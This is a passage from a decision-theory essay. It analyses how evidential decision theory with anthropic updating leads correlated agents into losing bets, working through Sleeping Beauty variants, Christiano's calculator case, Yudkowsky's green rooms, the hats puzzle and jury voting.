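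When the covariance is negative, the same effect makes EDT agents too cautious. Suppose the stakes are reversed, so that each bet wins $3 if its owner is the only one awake and loses $1 if both are. On Sunday, the policy of accepting is worth 1/2 × $3 − 1/2 × $2 = +$0.50. On waking, White and Black each value it at 1/3 × $3 − 2/3 × $2 = −$0.33, so they turn down the bet.

### Why the number of deciders enters squared

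In all these examples the bets are additive. Each decider places her own, and the account receives the sum. If x(w) is the result of a single bet in state w, then V(w) = K(w) × x(w), and the two values become:

Ex ante value of accepting = Σ P(w) × K(w) × x(w)

Interim EDT value of accepting, before rescaling = Σ P(w) × K(w)² × x(w)

The first K belongs there by anyone's lights, since two bets move twice as much money as one. Updating supplies the second.

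Conitzer points out the repetition in a footnote about Sleeping Beauty, using an example he credits to an anonymous reviewer. Beauty wakes once on Heads and twice on Tails. At each awakening she must choose Left, which pays 5 on Heads, or Right, which pays 2 on Tails. Before the toss, always choosing Left is worth 1/2 × 5 = 2.5 and always choosing Right is worth 1/2 × (2 + 2) = 2, so Left is better. But when she wakes, a thirder who follows EDT values Left at 1/3 × 5 = 1.67 and Right at 2/3 × (2 + 2) = 2.67. She chooses Right, because waking twice on Tails both raises her probability for Tails and doubles what she expects to collect on Tails.

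R. A. Briggs had constructed a Dutch book against such an agent, and *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* restates it with a small adjustable margin in the stakes. With the margin set at 1, Beauty is offered a bet on Sunday that wins 17 on Heads and loses 14 on Tails. At each awakening she is offered another that loses 19 on Heads and wins 6 on Tails. She accepts the Sunday bet because it is worth 1.5 to her. On waking, the thirder who follows EDT values the second bet at 2/3 × 12 − 1/3 × 19 = 1.67, so she accepts that too. She then loses 2 however the coin lands (17 − 19 on Heads, −14 + 12 on Tails). The squared weights are 1 for Heads and 4 for Tails, so she bets as though the probability of Heads were 1/5.

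Other combinations of views count the awakenings only once. A halfer who follows EDT includes their number when she calculates her winnings but not in her beliefs, and a thirder who follows CDT does the reverse. Conitzer explains that both accept a bet exactly when Σ P(w) × K(w) × x(w) is above zero, which is the ex ante test. Briggs proved that betting this way protects Beauty from Dutch books, assuming she has the same information each time she wakes. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) also observes that a halfer who follows EDT generally makes the same choices as a thirder who follows CDT.

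In the Left and Right example, the halfer who follows EDT compares 2.5 with 2 and the thirder who follows CDT compares 1.67 with 1.33, so both go Left. An observer who saw only their choices could not tell them apart.

Becoming a halfer wouldn't help White, and Conitzer's account of where the proof breaks down shows why. If Beauty's choice were evidence only about occasions on which she has exactly the same information as now, her expected winnings on other occasions would be a fixed amount, c, whether she accepted or declined, and c would drop out of the comparison. But White's choice is evidence about Black's, so c depends on what White does and no longer cancels. Conitzer, writing as a CDT thirder might, describes the halfer and the EDT agent as making separate mistakes that cancel exactly as long as the only positions like Beauty's are ones she can't tell apart from her own. White's position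 and Black's are alike but distinguishable. Halfers and thirders give "both" the same probability here, so when EDT counts Black's bet, no opposite error in White's beliefs offsets it.

### The calculator case

In 2021 the computer scientist Paul Christiano described a case that doesn't involve sleep, memory loss or people who might not exist. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* treats this case and the Dutch book as the two main objections to combining EDT with updating.

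An agent assigns 50% probability to a mathematical statement X, such as "139926 is a quadratic residue modulo 314159". This means that some square number leaves a remainder of 139926 when divided by 314159. Her calculator, which gives a wrong answer at random 1% of the time, reports that X is true. She can now take a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if it is false.

If she were alone in the universe, or cared only about her own money, she would value the bet at 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01 and refuse. Christiano supposes instead that the universe is so large that N copies of her face the same decision, each with her own calculator, and that she cares about their total winnings. Only copies whose calculators report "true" get the offer. There are 0.99N such copies if X is true and 0.01N if it is false.

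EDT value of accepting = 0.99 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01N × $1,000 = +$0.88N

Ex ante value of accepting = 1/2 × 0.99N × $1 − 1/2 × 0.01N × $1,000 ≈ −$4.5N

She accepts, and would do so for any possible loss below 99 × 99 = $9,801 per dollar she could win. She bets as though she were 99.99% sure of X, although her calculator justifies only 99% confidence. By the ex ante standard, the policy makes money only if the possible loss is below $99 per dollar.

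According to Christiano, she counts the calculator's report twice. She first uses it to update the odds on X from 1:1 to 99:1. She then considers how many copies are betting with her, which is 99 times as many if X is true as if it is false. But that ratio only reflects the calculators' reliability, which she already used to update. Christiano thinks EDT requires anyone who cares about all the copies to count them, so he would give up updating and choose by prior probabilities. Others reply that she is right both to update and to count the copies, because having more winners beside her is a real advantage.

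Here there are N people whether X is true or false. Only the number who see "true" varies, and that variation is enough for the formula for K. So the trouble doesn't come from not knowing how many people are awake, though White and Black might have left that impression.

X also has to be a fact that all the copies share. To illustrate this with a variant that is not part of Christiano's argument, suppose each copy tosses her own coin and her calculator reports the result with the same 1% error rate. Copies whose calculators report Heads are offered the bet on Heads. In a very large population, about 0.495N of these reports will be right and 0.005N will be wrong, however any one coin landed. If everybody with such a report accepts, the total is 0.495N × $1 − 0.005N × $1,000, or about −$4.5N. An EDT agent can work this out after seeing her own report, so she declines. The number of deciders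 no longer depends on what she is uncertain about, and her interim value agrees with the ex ante one.

### Why the other agent's bet looks good

When White wakes, she expects her own bet to lose $0.33 and Black's bet to win 2/3 × $1 = $0.67, so the expected gain comes entirely from Black's bet. On Sunday she would have expected Black's bet to lose money, because 1/2 × $1 − 1/4 × $3 = −$0.25. Her estimate changes because Black's bet loses only when Black is awake alone, and White now knows that she is awake too.

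Conitzer traces the error to this biased selection. It also occurs in his one-person version, where Beauty wakes in a white room and judges black-room bets by the cases that are still possible, which exclude the losing case.

The calculator case works the same way, though no state disappears completely. Another copy bets only if her calculator reports "true". If mine also reports "true", two independent calculators agree, and the odds on X are 99 × 99 to 1. At those odds, risking $1,000 to win $1 is an excellent bet. So each agent is right to think that her own bet is bad but that, given what she has seen, the others' bets are good.

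EDT recommends the bet only when the group has at least twelve agents. An agent's own bet has an expected value of −$9.01 to her, and each of the other N − 1 copies adds 0.99 × 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01 × $1,000 = $0.88, so it takes eleven others to outweigh her expected loss. Christiano's $0.88N is an approximation for large N, where her own bet has little effect on the total.

### Two agents with a sensor each

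Two agents are enough if the bet is less lopsided, as in this invented, smaller version of Christiano's case. Two agents share an account, and each has a sensor that fires with probability 0.9 if X is true and 0.1 if X is false. The sensors are independent given whether X is true, and the prior probability of X is 1/2. An agent whose sensor fires can take a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $12 if X is false, but she can't see the other sensor.

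Suppose my sensor fires, so my probability for X is 0.9. If X is true, the other sensor has also fired with probability 0.9, and I expect 1.9 bets in all. If X is false, I expect 1.1.

EDT value of accepting = 0.9 × 1.9 × $1 − 0.1 × 1.1 × $12 = $1.71 − $1.32 = +$0.39

Before the sensors report, the expected number of bets is 1.8 if X is true and 0.2 if it is false.

Ex ante value of accepting = 1/2 × 1.8 × $1 − 1/2 × 0.2 × $12 = $0.90 − $1.20 = −$0.30

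The same figures come out of the general formula, one state at a time.

| State | Prior P | Deciders K | Payoff V | P × V | P × K × V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X true, both sensors fire | 0.405 | 2 | +$2 | +0.81 | +1.62 |
| X true, one fires | 0.09 | 1 | +$1 | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| X false, both fire | 0.005 | 2 | −$24 | −0.12 | −0.24 |
| X false, one fires | 0.09 | 1 | −$12 | −1.08 | −1.08 |
| Neither fires | 0.41 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
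| Total | 1 | | | −0.30 | +0.39 |

The average of K is 1 here, so the last column needs no rescaling. Most of the winnings come when both sensors fire correctly, which gets double weight, while most of the losses come from a single false alarm, whose weight doesn't change. For a possible loss of L, the policy makes money on average only if L is below $9, but the agents accept the bet for any L up to about $15.50.

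An agent who learned by trial and error, judging each choice by what happened to the joint account afterwards, would also learn to accept the bet. Suppose the two agents play 1,000 rounds that match the probabilities exactly, and each keeps a private record of how much the account gained or lost in the rounds when her own sensor fired. Each sensor fires in 500 rounds, and each agent records a total gain of $195, or 39 cents per acceptance. Their records add up to a gain of $390, yet the account has fallen by $300. The totals differ because both agents recorded the net $690 gained in rounds when both sensors fired. Counting that sum only once gives the actual loss of $300.

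Evidence from pure reasoning, rather than from an instrument, can have the same effect as waking up in a white room. Suppose that two mathematicians with a joint account each work on a different statement. Each statement is true with probability 1/2, independently of the other, and each mathematician finds a proof if hers is true. One who succeeds may then bet that both statements are true, to win $1 or lose $1.50. Given her own proof, the chance that both are true is 1/2, and she expects her colleague to bet too if the other statement is true. Under EDT, the expected value of betting is therefore 1/2 × $2 − 1/2 × $1.50 = +$0.25. Before they started work, the expected value of a policy of betting after finding a proof was 1/4 × $2 − 1/2 × $1.50 = −$0.25.

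In a variant of the sensor game, each agent may bet that X is true if her sensor fires, or that X is false if it stays silent. She still wins $1 if she is right and loses $12 if she is wrong. Swapping "true" and "false" leaves the problem unchanged, so an agent with a silent sensor has the same reason to accept as one whose sensor has fired, and each should expect the other to make the same choice.

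There are now two deciders in every state. My own bet is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $12 = −$0.30. The other agent's sensor is right with probability 0.9 whether X is true or false, so her bet is also worth −$0.30 to me. Accepting is therefore worth −$0.60 under both EDT and the ex ante calculation, so both agents decline. The only change is that the number of bettors no longer depends on X, while the sensors, the stakes, the match between the agents and their concern for the joint account are the same as before.

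The same change fixes the calculator case. If copies who see "false" may bet against X on equal terms, all N copies bet regardless of whether X is true, and accepting is worth −$9.01N both before and after the calculators show their answers.

### How much the agents care about each other, and how closely they match

White counts Black's winnings because she wants the account to grow and because her own choice is evidence about Black's. Either of these can hold to a greater or lesser degree. Let a be the weight that White gives to a dollar of Black's compared with one of her own, so that a is 1 for a joint account and 0 for a selfish agent. Let r be the amount by which White's accepting raises the probability that Black, if awake, accepts. For perfect twins r is 1, and for agents whose choices are independent it is 0. With the $1 and $3 bet, the advantage of accepting over declining is:

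2/3 × $1 − 1/3 × $3 + 2/3 × a × r × $1 = (2ar − 1)/3 dollars

So White accepts only if a × r is above 1/2. This threshold is calculated from the $1 and $3 bet and is not a published result. If Black matches White's choice with probability m, whatever that choice is, then r = 2m − 1. For a joint account, where a = 1, White therefore accepts only if m is above 3/4. An agent who gives Black's money a weight of 0.6 (a) and whose choice shifts the probability of Black accepting by 0.8 (r) declines, because the product is 0.48, slightly below the threshold. With Conitzer's own stakes of 9 and 24, the product only needs to exceed 1/3.

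A selfish EDT agent declines the bet no matter how closely the other agent resembles her, so two selfish agents lose nothing. Two agents who care fully about each other accept it and lose 50 cents a run between them. Yet no degree of concern would have made accepting attractive on Sunday. White's own bet was then worth −$0.25 to her, and Black's was worth −$0.25 times a, her degree of concern for Black, so the more she cared about Black, the worse the policy should have looked.

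Armstrong works out how such agents' attitudes to each other affect what they will pay for a bet. In one version of his case, a fair coin determines which of two otherwise identical agents, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, exist. Only one exists on Heads, equally likely to be either, and both exist on Tails. The probabilities of Sleeping Beauty alone, Snow White alone and both are therefore 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, as they were for the rooms. Each agent who exists may buy a coupon that pays £1 on Tails. The middle column below gives the highest prices Armstrong's agents will pay, using the prior probabilities throughout. The last column, which is not his, gives the highest prices for the same payoffs when the agents update and then apply EDT.

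| What the agent values | Highest price by prior probabilities | Highest price under EDT after updating |
|---|---|---|
| Only her own winnings | £0.67 | £0.67 |
| The average winnings of those who exist | £0.50 | £0.67 |
| The total winnings | £0.67 | £0.80 |

The two prices are the same for the selfish agent because she counts only her own bet and K is never above 1 for her. The agent who values the total will pay up to 80 pence for a coupon, because her squared weights are 1 for Heads and 4 for Tails. The group should not pay more than 67 pence for it.

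An agent who cares about the average still overpays, by 17 pence compared with 13 for the agent who values the total. An average doesn't grow with the number of people who win, so K does not enter squared. But K still enters once, through her beliefs, and by her own prior standard it should not enter at all.

(Armstrong distinguishes two kinds of selfish agent, and the table shows the one who places no value on a world in which only the other agent exists. A selfish agent who also values whichever of them exists on Heads has the same payoffs as the one who cares about the average, and by the prior probabilities she too will pay no more than 50 pence.)

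Concern and correlation affect only the count an agent uses to work out the payoff. They don't change the count in her beliefs, which matters if she leaves that count out. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes ten people in separate cubicles. On Heads, one of them, picked at random, gets a red jacket, and on Tails all ten do. Anyone in red may accept a deal that pays a prize on Heads and costs $1 on Tails. If the prize is $4 and everyone in red accepts, the group's expected payoff is 1/2 × $4 − 1/2 × $10 = −$3.

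Suppose an agent sees her red jacket and does not update, so she still gives Heads a probability of 1/2. If she cares about all ten equally and is sure that they will match her, she also values accepting at −$3 and declines. But people with identical evidence may still differ in ways they are unaware of, or may care mainly about themselves. With a and r as before, she values accepting at 1/2 × $4 − 1/2 × $1 × (1 + 9ar), which is positive if a × r is below 1/3. She then accepts a bet that loses money, because she gives too little weight to the state with ten deciders. Had she updated, she would have thought Tails ten times as likely as Heads and declined, however weak the correlation.

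## One bet for a whole group of agents

The problem for EDT remains when White and Black share a single bet instead of placing separate ones, so it doesn't come from adding up several wins. Suppose the bookmaker offers the joint account one bet that wins $2 if both agents are awake and loses $3 if only one is. The bet goes ahead only if everyone awake accepts. The joint payoff in each state is the same as before, so EDT still values accepting at +$0.33 on waking, and the policy is still worth −$0.50 on Sunday.

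There is now only one bet, so we can no longer say that White expects her own bet to lose and Black's to win. The payoff is a fixed sum that doesn't grow with the number of deciders, so that number can affect White's valuation only through her beliefs. In a problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky posed in 2009, the effect on beliefs is enough to make an average loss of $20 look like a gain.

### Green rooms and red rooms

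The pseudonymous writer Ape in the coat quotes the problem in *Anthropical Paradoxes are Paradoxes of Probability Theory*. An experimenter uses the 256th binary digit of pi, which the agent does not know, as a coin. He makes 20 copies of her. On heads, he puts 18 in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. On tails, he puts 2 in green rooms and 18 in red rooms. He then asks every copy in a green room whether he should pay $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red room. If they all say yes, he does it. The agent cares about all the copies equally.

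If they say yes, the copies gain 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = $12 between them on heads, and lose 18 × $3 − 2 × $1 = $52 on tails. A copy who wakes in a green room updates to a 90% probability of heads, since 18 of the 20 copies see green on heads and only 2 do on tails.

Interim value of saying yes = 0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = +$5.60

Ex ante value of saying yes = 1/2 × $12 − 1/2 × $52 = −$20

Yudkowsky had in mind agents who answer as if they controlled every copy that reasons as they do. An EDT agent who is sure that the copies will all give the same answer makes the same calculation and says yes.

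If one run comes up heads and another comes up tails, 20 copies wake in green rooms across the two runs, 18 in a world that gains $12 and 2 in a world that loses $52. The average result for a green-room copy's world is (18 × $12 − 2 × $52) / 20 = $5.60, as each copy calculated. But this average counts the $12 gain 18 times and the $52 loss twice. Each happens only once, so the two runs together lose $40.

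### Paperclips

Yudkowsky first suspected that the agent was counting the other green-room copies twice, once in her probability for heads and again in the money they would receive. To test this, he replaced her with an agent who wants as many paperclips as possible and cares about no one, including herself. If all the green-room copies say yes, the experimenter makes one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. If they disagree, he destroys five. For an agent in a green room, saying yes is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6 paperclips. Beforehand, it was worth 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 3 = −1.

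The reversal still occurs even though no payoff depends on how many copies are in green rooms. It therefore does not require a literal joint account or any concern for the other copies. The copies only need a common goal, which could be making paperclips instead of money.

Yudkowsky took the problem as an argument that agents who could alter themselves would stop updating on evidence of this sort. He was uncomfortable with that conclusion. Someone who never updates on having these experiences rather than others seems unable to dismiss the idea that she is a Boltzmann brain, a mind formed by a chance fluctuation, with no real past.

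### Marbles

In the green-room problem, one can at least dispute the 90% answer. Some copy was bound to wake in a green room whatever the digit was, so if all the copies are "you", perhaps you have learned nothing and should keep your probability at 50%. Yudkowsky thought 50% and 90% were the only tenable answers.

A commenter who called himself Psy-Kosh ruled out the first of them with a version that involves no copying. Twenty ordinary people meet and discuss strategy for as long as they like. The experimenter has two buckets of 20 marbles, one with 18 green and 2 red, the other with 2 green and 18 red, and the coin determines which he uses. Each person draws a marble without looking, keeps it, and then sees its colour in private. The experimenter asks everyone with a green marble the same question as before, with the same payoffs.

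Let one of the twenty be Alice. Before the draw, she had a probability of 1/2 × 18/20 = 0.45 of drawing green from the mostly green bucket and 0.05 of drawing it from the other. After drawing green, she assigns the mostly green bucket a probability of 0.45 / 0.5 = 90%. She knows who and where she is, and her evidence is as ordinary as a ball drawn from a bag. The values of saying yes are again +$5.60 and −$20. A bookmaker could also turn the average loss into a certain one by first offering the group a bet that pays $50 on tails and costs $20 on heads. They take it because its expected value is $15, and after they also say yes to the marble bet, they have lost $8 in total on heads or $2 on tails.

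As Ape in the coat observes, anybody who took the green rooms as a reason not to update on waking must now take the marbles as a reason not to update at all, which is much harder to accept. Radford Neal, replying in *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments*, considers the 90% beyond dispute and says that denying it means giving up probability theory.

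A second, private bet in Ape in the coat's essay supports him. Each person guesses how the coin fell, winning $10 if right and losing $10 if wrong. If everyone guesses according to the colour of her own marble, 18 of the 20 are right whichever bucket was used, and each person gains $8 on average. Anybody who stayed at 50% after seeing her marble would miss out on this gain.

According to Ape in the coat, the group can't use such good evidence because somebody always sees green. Alice learns something from her green marble because she might have drawn red. But both buckets contain green marbles, so "the people with green marbles say yes" amounts to "the group says yes", and the group cannot make its answer depend on the coin in that way.

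Suppose instead that only Alice's answer counts. If she says yes on green and no on red, the policy is worth 0.45 × $12 − 0.05 × $52 = +$2.80 before the draw. Neal similarly says that someone who drew green and found a way to force everyone to take the bet would be right to do so. Alice's evidence is valuable to the group if it agreed beforehand to act on hers, but worthless if whoever happens to have that evidence decides for everyone.

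*Solve Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem*, a puzzle on the forum LessWrong, simplifies the story further. Ten people want to raise money for a charity, and an organizer flips a coin. On heads he makes one of them, picked at random, a "decider", and on tails he makes nine of them deciders. They don't learn how many deciders there are. If all the deciders say "yea", the charity gets $1,000 on tails and $100 on heads. If they all say "nay", it gets $700 either way, and if they disagree it gets nothing. Before anyone learns whether they are a decider, "yea" is worth $550 on average and "nay" $700. A person who learns that she is a decider thinks tails 90% likely and values "yea" at 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910. Nobody can lose money here, but ten EDT agents would say "yea" when made deciders, and the charity would get $150 less on average than if they said "nay".

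### The Puzzle of the Hats

In these problems, the bet goes ahead only if everyone asked agrees. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2010), in *The Puzzle of the Hats*, study a case in which one volunteer is enough. They started from a mathematical puzzle by Todd Ebert that shows the same gap between individual and group, except that in Ebert's puzzle the gap favours the group.

In Ebert's puzzle, each of three players gets a black or a white hat, decided by a fair coin toss. Each player can see the other two hats but not her own, and must either guess her own colour or pass. The group wins a prize if at least one player guesses right and nobody guesses wrong. The best plan is for anyone who sees two hats of the same colour to guess the opposite colour, and for everyone else to pass. This plan wins in six of the eight possible distributions of hats, although each guess has only an even chance of being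 right. Over the eight distributions, the players make six right guesses and six wrong ones. Each right guess occurs in a different distribution, but the wrong guesses all occur in the two distributions where all three hats match.

Rabinowicz wanted to turn this into a Dutch book. Let A be the proposition that the hats are not all the same colour, which has probability 3/4. Once the lights are on, at least one player sees two hats of the same colour. If A is true, only the player with the odd hat sees this, and if A is false, all three do. For a player who sees two matching hats, A depends only on the colour of her own hat, so her credence in A (the probability she gives it) is 1/2.

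Before the lights come on, a bookmaker sells the group a bet that costs $3 and pays $4 if A is true. Afterwards he offers to buy one such bet back for $2. If several players volunteer to sell, he picks one of them at random. The players share their money and want only to increase the total, and each can draw on it without consulting the others. The first bet is fair at a credence of 3/4 in A, and the second at 1/2.

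| | Hats not all alike (3/4) | Hats all alike (1/4) |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | +$1 | −$3 |
| Second bet | −$2 | +$2 |
| Total | −$1 | −$1 |

If someone always sells the second bet, the bookmaker makes a dollar every time.

A bookmaker can guarantee a profit from a husband and wife who give different probabilities to a proposition by selling a bet to one and buying it from the other for less. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2011), in *Bets on Hats*, take this example from the philosopher David Christensen. They explain that the hats are more troubling because the players have the same prior, update correctly, and know this about one another, whereas one spouse must think that the other started from different assumptions or reasoned badly.

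The bookmaker can also make the two bets at the same time if the group has a fourth member, Diana, who has no hat and cannot see anyone else's. Her credence in A is 3/4 while at least one of the others has a credence of 1/2, so the bookmaker can sell to Diana and buy from the others. One of the players is bound to reach a credence of 1/2, but it would not help them to lower their credence to 1/2 in advance for that reason. The chance of A is 3/4, and the player who will think it is 1/2 does not know the colour of her own hat, which both of the others know.

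### The argument for refusing

Bovens and Rabinowicz conclude that rational players will not sell the second bet, so the Dutch book fails. Suppose everyone plans to volunteer on seeing two hats alike, and Alice sees two hats alike. If A is true, she is the only volunteer, so staying back saves the group $2. If A is false, Bob and Carol will volunteer anyway, so the group gains $2 without her. Volunteering is therefore worth 1/2 × (−$2) + 1/2 × $2 = 0 to the group, and staying back is worth 1/2 × $2 = $1. Since Alice can improve the plan by changing only her own part, it is not a Nash equilibrium.

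The same is true if the others each volunteer with some probability p between 0 and 1. If the hats are all alike, at least one of Bob and Carol volunteers with probability 1 − (1 − p)², so staying back is worth p(2 − p) dollars. This is always positive, while volunteering is still worth nothing. The only symmetric equilibrium left is for nobody to volunteer.

In *Bets on Hats*, Bovens and Rabinowicz correct this analysis, which assumed that a player who sees two different hats will stay back. If everybody volunteers whatever she sees, no player can change the result by herself, so this is also an equilibrium, and the bookmaker gets his dollar. They set this equilibrium aside because it does not survive small mistakes. A player who sees two different hats knows that the bet will lose, so she gains nothing by volunteering, and if both of the others stayed back by mistake, she would cause the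 loss on her own.

The two philosophers also draw a moral about probability. Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 to measure a person's degree of belief by the odds at which she will bet. But suppose that the players did sell at the odds that match their credence. If A is true, the bookmaker is certain to take Alice's offer, and if A is false he takes it only one time in three. Given that Alice gets to sell, the probability of A is

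(1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 3/4

so a price of $2 is too low. They compare this to betting on snow through a friend who will drive to the bookmaker in the morning. If it is going to snow, the night will probably be cold and the friend's car may not start, so most of the bets that actually get placed are the ones that lose. In their first paper on the subject, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2009), in *A Dutch Book for Group Decision-Making?*, use this argument for players who want money for themselves, and I think it fits them better. A player who cares about the group's total doesn't mind which of the volunteers the bookmaker picks.

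An EDT agent accepts these probabilities but objects to the step in which Alice stays back while Bob and Carol come forward. If the hats are all alike, the three of them are in the same position, and Alice expects the others to do whatever she does. Bovens and Rabinowicz themselves call the informal version of the argument "fishy", because if it persuaded Alice to leave the bet to the others, it would persuade them too, and nobody would sell. They look for an equilibrium instead. But the test for an equilibrium holds the other players' choices fixed while one player's choice varies, and an EDT agent who is sure the others will choose as she does cannot do that.

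### A better price

At $2, an EDT agent is indifferent between volunteering and staying back, since both are worth nothing to her. Suppose the bookmaker offers a higher price c. Given that she volunteers on seeing two hats alike, the bet goes ahead for certain, and she values it at c − $2. Before the lights come on, however, the policy is worth c − $3. So at any price between $2 and $3, the EDT players sell a bet that loses money on average. Because the group has already bought at $3, the bookmaker is certain to profit.

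Bovens and Rabinowicz choose a price of $8/3, about $2.67. The group now gains $8/3 if the hats are all alike and loses $4/3 if they are not, so the bookmaker makes 33 cents if the bet goes ahead. Everyone staying back is no longer an equilibrium, because if Alice knew that the others would stay back, she would value volunteering at 1/2 × $8/3 − 1/2 × $4/3 = +$2/3. Everyone volunteering is still not an equilibrium, because staying back would then be worth 1/2 × $8/3 = $4/3.

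The group does best to appoint one player, say Alice, who sells if she sees two hats alike, while the others never sell. Alice sees two hats alike in four of the eight distributions. In two of these, all the hats match and the group wins. In the other two, her hat is the odd one out and the group loses. The plan is worth 1/4 × $8/3 − 1/4 × $4/3 = +$1/3 ex ante, compared with 1/4 × $8/3 − 3/4 × $4/3 = −$1/3 if everyone volunteers. As with the marbles, the group can benefit from the evidence once it decides whose evidence will count.

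But to appoint somebody the players have to talk beforehand. If they can't, and nothing distinguishes them, the best they can do is to volunteer at random. For this to be an equilibrium, a player who sees two hats alike must find volunteering and staying back equally good, so that

(8/3)p − (4/3)p² = 2/3

which gives p = 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293. Bovens and Rabinowicz put the ex ante value of this plan at $0.138. The bookmaker cannot be sure of a profit. If the hats do not all match, the one player who sees two alike stays back 71% of the time, and he then loses $1 on the first bet.

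The players would have chosen the same 0.293 in the dark. If everyone volunteers with probability p on seeing two hats alike, the plan is worth

Ex ante value = −p + (2/3)(1 − (1 − p)³)

and this is highest when (1 − p)² = 1/2. A theorem in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) explains why. Suppose that all the players follow the same plan and share one payoff, and that one of them could improve matters by switching to another act. Then they could also improve matters if they all shifted a little probability towards that act, so the shared plan was not the best one available. A plan that is best among the symmetric ones must therefore be an equilibrium. The advantage of randomizing is not peculiar to hats: *Optimal Symmetric Strategies in Multi-Agent Systems with Decentralized Information* (2023) gives a simple example of a team with private information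 in which identical randomized strategies beat identical deterministic ones.

### What an EDT player does with the hats

Bovens and Rabinowicz don't calculate what EDT recommends for the hats, so the figures here are not theirs. If an EDT player must either volunteer or stay back, and is sure that the others will choose as she does, she expects to gain $2/3 by volunteering and nothing by staying back, so she volunteers. All three players reason this way, and the group loses 33 cents on average, or 33 cents for certain when the first bet is included. The claim that no Dutch book is possible against these players therefore depends on their treating one another's choices as independent.

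Now let her randomize. Suppose she thinks that whatever probability she chooses, the others will choose the same, though each uses her own randomizing device. On seeing two hats alike, she gives equal weight to the losing state and the winning one, and so she values p at

Interim EDT value = −(2/3)p + (4/3)(1 − (1 − p)³)

This is highest when (1 − p)² = 1/6, which makes p about 0.59, twice the best figure.

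| Plan on seeing two hats alike | Value to a player who sees them | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody volunteers | 0 | 0 |
| Everybody volunteers | +$0.67 | −$0.33 |
| Only Alice volunteers | +$0.67 to Alice, +$1.33 to the others | +$0.33 |
| Each volunteers with probability 0.293 | +$0.67 | +$0.14 |
| Each volunteers with probability 0.59 | +$0.85 | +$0.03 |

Three of these plans look equally good to Alice when she sees two hats alike, although ex ante one loses 33 cents, one gains 14 cents and one gains 33 cents. EDT picks a plan that looks better to her than any of these three and earns the group 3 cents.

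At this price, a randomizing device keeps the EDT players from losing money, though they collect only about a fifth of what they could have. At the original price of $2, the device makes things worse. An EDT player without it is indifferent, but one who can randomize values volunteering with probability p at −p + 1 − (1 − p)³ dollars. She therefore volunteers with probability 0.42, which she values at 38 cents, and the group loses 23 cents on average. The best symmetric plan at $2 is never to volunteer, as Bovens and Rabinowicz recommend.

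Selfish players who treat one another as independent also volunteer too often. Bovens and Rabinowicz compare them to fishermen who send out so many boats that they overfish and barely make a living. At $8/3, each selfish player would volunteer with probability 0.63, the probability at which her expected gain is zero. The EDT players volunteer almost as often, at 0.59, although they want nothing for themselves.

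Bovens and Rabinowicz distinguish three attitudes a player can take toward the rest of the group. She can ignore them and sell whenever the price exceeds her credence, agree on a plan with them, or predict them as independent deciders and randomize. An EDT player who cannot randomize acts like the first player, but she does so because she has considered the others and expects them all to come forward with her.

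### Voting on private evidence

Committees face decisions with the same structure as these artificial cases about hats and marbles. Bovens and Rabinowicz compare the bet to the decision of a jury that must be unanimous to convict. One vote of "innocent" is enough to acquit, just as one volunteer is enough to sell the bet. All the jurors want the right verdict, and each has formed her own, possibly mistaken impression of the evidence.

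A juror's vote of "innocent" makes a difference only if everybody else votes "guilty". If the others are voting on their impressions, they must all have found the defendant guilty, and eleven such impressions outweigh one. So a juror who thinks the defendant innocent should vote "guilty", although it seems obvious that an honest juror should vote according to her impression. But if all the jurors follow this advice, they will convict even a defendant whom they all believe innocent. As in the hats puzzle at the higher price, the solution is to vote "innocent" with some probability between zero and one.

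Austen-Smith and Banks showed in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996) that it is not in general rational for everyone to vote sincerely, meaning on their private evidence, even when all the voters want the same thing. This need not harm the group. McLennan argues in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation* (1998) that if a group of sincere voters would do better on average than any one of its members, then a group of strategic voters can too. He derives this from simple properties of games in which everyone has the same interests.

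The pivotal juror, like Alice in the argument for refusing, holds the other votes fixed, but jurors who follow EDT do not. In an invented example, three such jurors try a defendant who is guilty with probability 1/2, and each juror's impression is right 80% of the time. Compared with convicting, acquitting an innocent defendant is worth +1 and acquitting a guilty one −3. Jurors who think the defendant guilty vote "guilty". A juror who thinks him innocent expects an acquittal if she votes "innocent". If she votes "guilty", she expects the others who share her impression to do the same, leading to a conviction. Voting "innocent" is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 to her.

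Before the trial, however, the policy has a negative expected value. At least one juror will have an impression of innocence with probability 0.992 if the defendant is innocent and 0.488 if he is guilty, so the policy is worth 1/2 × 0.992 × 1 − 1/2 × 0.488 × 3 = −0.24. Convicting everybody would be better, since that is worth zero. The best symmetric plan is for jurors to vote "innocent" on only about 21% of the occasions when they have that impression, which is worth 0.03 ex ante. Bovens and Rabinowicz remark that the optimal percentage can be surprisingly low. EDT jurors who can randomize vote "innocent" on 55% of those occasions, and their plan is worth −0.03.

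Changing a group's voting rule is sometimes easier than changing how its members vote. Bovens and Rabinowicz imagine an expedition to the Congo that must vote on whether a forest contains okapis. The animals are hard to spot but hard to mistake for anything else, so one sighting is much stronger evidence than one failure to see any. If the group needs a majority to report that there are okapis, a member who saw none may do better to vote yes some of the time. If the group lowers the threshold, its members can vote according to what they saw.

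A higher threshold works in the hats case. Suppose the bookmaker needs three volunteers before he can buy the second bet, and each player volunteers on seeing two hats alike. If the hats are not all the same colour, only one player volunteers and there is no sale. If they are, all three volunteer and the group gains $2. At the original price, this policy is worth 50 cents before the players see any hats and a dollar to a player who sees two alike, so an EDT player volunteers and is right to. Her probabilities and her confidence in the others are the same as before, but the sale now depends on the number of volunteers, which reveals whether the hats match.

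## What causal decision theory recommends

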